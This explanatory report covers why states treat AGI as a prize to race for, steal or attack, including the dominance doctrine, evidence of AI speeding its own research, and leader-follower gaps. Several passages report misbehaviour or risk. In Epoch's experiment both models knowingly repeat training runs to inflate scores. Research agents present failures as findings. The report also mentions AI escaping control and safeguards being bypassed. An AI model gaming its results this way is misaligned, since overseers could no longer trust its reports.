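# Why states treat artificial general intelligence as a prize to steal or pre-empt

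## The claim, its terms and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, including economic, military and research work. Several American companies say they are trying to build it, and the head of the Chinese firm Alibaba has announced the same aim. Many strategists expect that the first state with AGI will gain an advantage its rivals could never reverse. Donald Trump voiced this idea in September 2026, when he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the remark as evidence that Americans now see themselves as racing China.

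The expectation bears on war and peace because of what it gives other governments reason to do. The reasoning has five steps:

1. AGI can be built.
2. A lead in AGI grows, or at least lasts.
3. The lead gives its holder power over rivals.
4. Rivals see this coming.
5. So rivals race to get there first, steal the leader's work, or attack it.

### How the steps connect

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the core of this argument the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents argue that a developer that builds AGI could keep its lead by automating research. In their view, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, the pace of progress depends on the quality of the best available system rather than on human experts. The developer with the better system then improves faster, and the gap widens. *Crucial Considerations in ASI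 Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the same argument and adds that the initial lead could be small.

In another version of the argument, the leader's advantage in capability grows even if its lead in months does not. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that if AI speeds up research enough, a rival a few months behind could be many technological generations behind. The gap in capability is the delay multiplied by the rate of progress, so if research runs ten times faster than before, a follower six months behind lacks advances that would once have taken five years.

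An AI that can do military research could produce many new weapons and defences in quick succession, which is supposed to give the state that has it power over its rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in AI with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the most contested point in the argument is whether such an advantage would work against a state that has them.

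The claims about building AGI, keeping a lead and turning that lead into power can together be called the feasibility premise. They concern technology and military strength, while the rest of the argument concerns what governments believe and do. A government can act on the premise even if it is false. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI could give the United States lasting dominance, yet they warn that adversaries who perceive such a threat may take extreme action to prevent it. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that stability depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers believe about it. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues in detail that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. He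 may well be right, but his argument can calm a crisis only if the leaders involved accept it.

States can also be slow to recognise AGI's importance. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leadership had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and Rendall and colleagues still judge that China does not appear determined to race to anything beyond AGI.

The five steps rest on two unstated assumptions: that the leader would use its power against others, and that it can control what it builds. Patell and Guest treat the first as a separate question from whether the power is attainable, and a rival may be unsure about both. Amadori and colleagues identify the second as the point where the dominance doctrine differs from the view that superintelligent AI would escape human control and destroy or disempower everyone. The case for racing or stealing depends heavily on control, since nobody gains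 from owning a machine that nobody can direct. The case for attacking depends on it much less, because a government that expects its rival's AI to escape control still has a reason to stop the project. The IAPS analysis notes that a runaway American system would be no better for Beijing than an American victory.

The possible responses also conflict. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to use faster than the Americans do. A government with that plan would want good spies inside American laboratories and would have little wish to see those laboratories destroyed.

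### The terms

Writers define AGI in different ways. Kreps and colleagues found a common core in the definitions used by contributors to their edited collection: a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with some autonomy. Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself. Defining AGI this way builds in part of the argument that a lead would grow. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In most versions of the argument, the overwhelming advantage would come from superintelligence, and AGI is the stage that would bring it within reach.

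A *first-mover advantage* is whatever a state gains by reaching AGI before its rivals rather than after them. It may be modest, such as a few years of stronger software exports. A *decisive strategic advantage* is the extreme case, a position from which one state can get its way on everything that matters and which it can keep indefinitely. A monopoly that ends when the next country catches up does not qualify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two cases in between. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrent still held. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance, which rests on *second strike*, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy has hit it first.

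The *leader* is the state or company that is ahead in AI development, and the *follower* is the one trying to catch up. Each term covers both states and companies. Private firms build the leading American models, but foreign governments may not see much difference between those firms and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted the success of AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind surpassed human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

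*Compute is* the computing power used to train and run AI models, in practice large numbers of specialised chips. Training produces *model weights*, a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. *Algorithmic insights* are the methods and know-how that let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Unlike weights, an employee can carry them in memory. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower learn from the leader's system without access to its weights. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so there is no need to steal them.

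A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a *pre-emptive attack* hits a rival believed to be about to strike. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China did not yet have a bomb, so an attack would have been preventive. Had Washington instead bombed Chinese aircraft in the belief that they were about to take off for an American base, the attack would have been pre-emptive. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful and that merely preventive war usually is not. Many writers on AI use "pre-empt" for both, and Mueller's own heading "protect and preempt" covers strikes on capabilities that an adversary has yet to develop. Nearly all the attacks that these writers have in mind are preventive. One proposal, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), would turn the threat of such attacks into a system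 of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

### Where the idea came from

The argument predates most of the technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. He guessed this would happen in 1978. Good also considered rivalry between states, and wanted there to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he cheerfully supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

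Good named the process an "intelligence explosion" in his better-known 1965 essay, which organism.earth excerpts. An "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could set off the explosion by designing better ones. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but later writers kept his idea that machines could set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines.

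Shulman and Armstrong turned it into an argument about arms races. They described an "AI Manhattan Project" in which a government seeks a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and they thought this lead might let the government safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom thought that whether a project could gain such an advantage depended largely on whether AI would go from human-level to far superhuman in less time than the nearest follower usually lags behind a technological leader.

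In a chapter of *Situational Awareness* on laboratory security, Aschenbrenner argued that American firms were leaving model weights and algorithmic insights open to Chinese theft, and that the firms could not protect these without government help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a state that is behind in AI to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argued that the leading AI powers already face this threat.

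Good had worried about machines in conflict, but later writers became increasingly concerned with what governments would do to one another before the decisive machine existed. By 2025 they were discussing how states that feared losing a race might bomb computer facilities.

### Why writers reach for the atomic bomb

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence with that of nuclear weapons, then examines how far the comparison holds. The comparison appeals because the US government began the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the first bombs, for fear that an enemy would get there first. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the project consumed 0.4% of American GDP. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended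 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The bomb is also the closest history has come to a test of a technological monopoly. The United States tested its first weapon in 1945 and had a monopoly until the Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its own in 1949. Some people wanted to make that monopoly permanent, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise known as a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not launch them. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a state with a large AI lead could keep its monopoly with far fewer deaths and resources than the United States would have needed in the 1940s. If so, American restraint in those years is weak evidence about what a state leading in AI would do.

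Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the same history, about secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve in the reactions needed for a bomb. His colleague Leo Szilard pestered him to keep the result unpublished, and he reluctantly agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out. With no published figure to expose the mistake, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that in Aschenbrenner's account doomed it. This account puts a great deal of weight on one measurement, but it does show how a single withheld finding, the equivalent of an algorithmic insight, could matter as much as a piece of equipment.

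The physical requirements of AI development have come to resemble those of nuclear weapons more closely. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong wrote that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware. Training an advanced model now takes vast numbers of scarce chips. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) likens those chips to enriched uranium and plutonium, because in both cases the end product cannot be made without the physical input.

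The comparison with nuclear weapons is most misleading about theft. Someone who steals a bomb has one bomb, and someone who steals the design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, as the Soviet Union did. Model weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without removing the original. The owner may not notice, and the copy is immediately as capable as the original. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos, but a duplicate bomb is ready to use, while stolen weights do nothing until the thief has the chips to run them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and that the nuclear analogy encourages too much confidence that governments can control the spread of models.

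Copying is also a problem for the argument that a lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if well-resourced states can steal weights, a competitor with the skill to use and improve the stolen model can keep catching up, so a huge advantage is unlikely. Anyone who expects a lasting monopoly therefore has to assume that the leader can keep its weights secret. Aschenbrenner accepts this, which is why so much of his case for an American victory concerns laboratory security. A follower that can copy the weights and has the compute to run them has less reason to attack the data centre where they are stored.

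## Can AI be made general, and can it speed up its own development?

The argument starts from the claim that someone can build AGI. Most versions add that AI will take over improving AI, which is a narrower skill than general intelligence. A system could be excellent at designing and testing machine-learning methods and still be unreliable at drafting a treaty or planning a supply route. But AI that speeds up AI research also brings forward whatever that research can eventually produce, and AI companies are aiming for generality. Much of the dispute about when AGI will arrive is therefore now about how far AI can speed up its own development.

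### The feedback loop

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If that research produces better systems, those systems can do more of the next round, or do it faster, until people have little left to contribute. AI companies call the full version of this process recursive self-improvement. Even then, progress might not accelerate. Better AI supplies more research effort, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Progress speeds up only if the supply of research effort grows faster than the effort each improvement requires.

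A simple model makes this condition exact. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research effort it supplies. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. If *r* is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates, and the formula implies an unlimited number of doublings within about three and a half times the length of the first. No physical system can do that, so *r* would have to fall at some point. The consequences for a rival state depend on how capable the leader's AI would have become by then.

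Nobody has a good measurement of *r*. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. One difficulty is that some methods give large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Past software progress may therefore have depended on growth in compute, in which case it would slow if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is real but small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. This is a guess about private practice, and Davidson asks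 the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

### What could slow it down

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI makes a laboratory's staff ten times faster but the laboratory has no more chips than before, they will soon be waiting for experiments to finish. The laboratory can buy more chips only as fast as the industry makes them, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Better algorithms can get more out of the existing chips without replacing them.

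Some tests are slow however many chips a company has. A large training run, for example, can take months. AI meant to do research in other fields, such as drugs or missiles, also needs results from clinics and test ranges, whose speed doesn't depend on computing power.

Judgement about what to test may be the hardest part to speed up. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, built a personal model to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from the increase in the company's code output. Readers objected that a company may test many more ideas in code and still find good ones about as often as before. If AI can only help with coding, a researcher who spends half the day on other work can at most double their output, even if coding takes no time.

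### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct public evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR unusual access to its internal data. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

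METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of METR's evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

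METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

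In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's 80% gives AI too much credit, because compute for experiments, as distinct from training, also contributed. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so when both inputs grow by the same factor, compute supplies nearly half of the gain. Allowing for this, he puts the share due to AI below 50%. On this account, AI does speed up its own development, but anyone who can limit a laboratory's research compute can still slow the process.

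If overall AI progress doubled in speed, researchers' productivity would have to rise by much more. Capability grows with training compute and with better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster now, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the required factor at two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also run out faster when people find them faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

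Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, adds that naive extrapolation of compounding gains would lead to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that no constraint on progress tightens as the pace rises, which one year of data from one company cannot establish. The factor of ten also depends heavily on the assumed weights for labour and compute, so it is best read as a sign that a modest-looking doubling would need a very large change in how people work.

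The reader has to take much of METR's case on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and much of what it saw concerned tasks with clear answers. The unreleased models matter to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks data from recent internal models rule out that reading.

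Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the models of mid-July were already past the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

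In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude evaluators rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which Epoch AI had devised for a list of more than sixty AI research tasks. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%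 of the work, and had full autonomy in none of it.

These ratings come from the company's own models, which may rate themselves too favourably. The index also tracks who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring speed. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, and it compared two models with each other, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities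 relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Proofs and papers

Outside the laboratories' own research, the most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it must take to solve a basic logic problem. Lance Fortnow discusses the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also produced a refutation, and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm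 for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of it with no human input.

These results refute the claim that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence that AI can do AI research, because most research lacks an equivalent of mathematics' proof checkers. A proof checker can verify whether an argument is correct, so thousands of agents can try and fail until one succeeds. Much of AI research involves deciding which question deserves an experiment and whether the experiment answered it, and no program can reliably check either decision.

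Epoch AI tested how well models manage without that help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar running times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

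Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although the transcripts show that they knew what this would do. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory that relied on such reports would need people to check all of them, which would use up much of the time saved. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the human paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the known method, but neither model fully solved the task. The models evidently had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. Epoch has so far run the test on only one innovation, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have done.

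In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less constrained task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

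The human graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. Their judgement was much worse. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests and then presented the failures as findings. They had AI review their drafts repeatedly. Those reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Each agent spent less than half its budget for model use. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software reproduced nearly all of these failures.

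The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. But the papers were poor enough that bias is unlikely to explain the verdict. A bigger concern is that stronger models have already replaced both of the ones Kirgis and colleagues used.

METR's findings are compatible with these failures. In most research at Anthropic, people work with AI, so they can choose the questions while the AI does the engineering. AI can speed up its own development this way for some time, but progress still depends on how many researchers there are and how good they are. Kirgis and colleagues also admit that they do not know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. Some of it is raising a known score by trial and error, which agents do well. If that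 kind of work is enough to produce systems with better judgement, AI could take over its own development before any agent has written a publishable paper. If it isn't, human researchers will set the pace for longer than one would expect from the coding figures.

### The sceptical case

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against a fast transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Organisations have to rearrange their work around a new tool, and they do so slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Much of the knowledge a capable system needs also comes only from real-world use, which limits how fast it can accumulate. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to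 treating intelligence as something that turns into power once there is enough of it, since people equipped with AI become more powerful too.

Both helped run the experiments on unpublished papers, and their newsletter set out the lesson in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). The article argues that research tasks where success is easy to verify cover only a narrow part of research. Agents now make progress on such tasks, which has prompted speculation that recursive self-improvement is close.

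Other sceptics distrust the benchmarks. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes a cycle in which researchers recognise that a new test is within reach of current techniques, and laboratories then work directly on raising the score. A rising index may therefore partly reflect companies' efforts to raise it. This concern applies to METR's headline figure, which rests on such an index, although METR suspected that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than others did.

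Tests on ordinary office work give the sceptics some support. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models attempt tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards applied to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial at Epoch, AI had failed every task. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. By the definition used here, that is strong evidence that AGI does not yet exist, but much weaker evidence that it is far off, given how quickly the scores have risen.

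The argument that adoption will be slow is strongest for the wider economy and weakest inside the companies that make AI. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, in a workplace where staff understand the tool, can change their own procedures and need no regulator's permission to use it. A state hoping to gain from AGI through economic growth would have to wait for millions of firms to reorganise, but only a few laboratories need to do so for AI to speed up its own research. Armed forces would also take time to use the results, but a rival watching those laboratories would have reason for concern before the wider economy had changed much.

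### How forecasts have fared

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which assumed existing trends would continue, were also too cautious. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

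People close to the research have made the same mistake. Mowshowitz records that Ryan Greenblatt, whose modelling Cotra drew on, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before their experiments and found errors in both directions. Nearly all the collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. Their median estimate of the chance that the agents would write a paper worth accepting was 30%, but neither agent came close.

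AI progress has been slower than the most aggressive forecasts predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the transition to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before accounting for changes in compute, staffing or AI's own contribution.

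Not long ago, many people expected slower progress. A 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Todd's record covers a short period and mostly things that are easy to count, such as benchmark scores and revenue, so it cannot show that forecasts of AGI itself are too cautious. Good's date of 1978 also shows that enthusiasts can be wrong by decades. But a government that had planned around the superforecasters' predictions since early 2025 would have underestimated progress by 2026, while one that believed the company leaders would have been at most a year early.

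## Would the leader's advantage grow or shrink?

As Shulman and Armstrong pointed out, when progress speeds up, a lead can stay the same in months but grow in capability. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both work at the same steady pace. The leader then hands part of its research to AI and doubles its pace. Six months later the follower reaches the same point and doubles its pace in the same way. It is still six months behind, but the leader has made twelve months of progress at the old pace during those six months, so the gap in capability has doubled. A follower that never speeds up falls further behind in both time and capability.

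| Months since the leader doubled its pace | Follower doubles its pace at month 6: gap in progress | Same case: gap on the calendar | Follower never speeds up: gap in progress | Same case: gap on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| 24 | 12 | 6 | 30 | 15 |

Stealing the leader's model would let a follower catch up, but would not necessarily speed up its research. If the slower follower stole the model at month 0, it would catch up as soon as it could run the copy. Six months later it would be three months behind again, unless the stolen model had also made its research faster.

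Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the same conversion to real models. It compares the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Mozilla puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the leaders can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models have been improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If that continued, the lag would shrink.

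### What widens a lead

Whether a follower speeds up as the leader did depends on what made the leader faster. If the cause was AI that does research, the follower can expect the same help once its own models are as good, if it can run enough of them and test what they suggest. Both take compute, and followers have much less of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers use most of their compute for experiments, so one with less compute can try fewer ideas.

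A follower with the leader's staff but a tenth of its compute would make progress about a third as fast if it had to discover everything for itself, according to the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic. If most of the researchers were AI systems, having less compute would also reduce the follower's labour, and its speed would fall towards a tenth of the leader's. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the leaders' advantage from running more AI researchers was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

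The imbalance also exists between countries. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This is partly because the US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful training chips in October 2022. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe this shock alongside the arrival of ChatGPT a month later.

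Export controls don't fully stop China from getting chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese companies can also rent computing power through the cloud. Epoch AI nevertheless thought it unlikely that the gap between the United States and China would narrow much in the next two or three years. It was much less sure beyond that, because China may learn to make competitive chips of its own. Export controls can therefore widen a lead for some years, but they also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls useless.

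A leader can also keep its best models to itself, so that its own researchers benefit but rivals cannot train on the models' outputs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders of computer systems, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that attackers could easily get round its safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index also places GLM-5.3 just slightly behind Mythos Preview. Restricting the model gave defenders a head start of some months but did not give Anthropic a lasting monopoly on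 the ability.

### What closes it

Followers often learn from a release that something is possible, and can then work out how to do it. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used limited public information to come close to reproducing it within seven months. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI uses both cases to show how knowledge leaks out of leading laboratories, but doubts that this can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance.

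Published methods and staff who change jobs also help both sides. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but the leaders recruit too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at China's DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. DeepSeek was short of chips, so it had a reason to invent methods that save compute. It published them, so companies with ten times the chips can also use them, and the gap stays the same if both sides gain equally.

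Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because only the developer that is behind has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer match broad capabilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. The gains shrink as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while models trained on its outputs scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. A developer that relies on copying also stays behind by however long the copying takes, and it needs ideas or compute that the leader lacks in order to overtake it.

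Once someone reaches a level of capability, falling costs spread it quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to less than fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive.

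These are prices for using a model of a given quality, so they measure how soon a once-leading capability becomes cheap to use, but not whether the next leading model is getting cheaper to build. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can test both. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, though some Chinese companies keep models closed and some American ones release weights.

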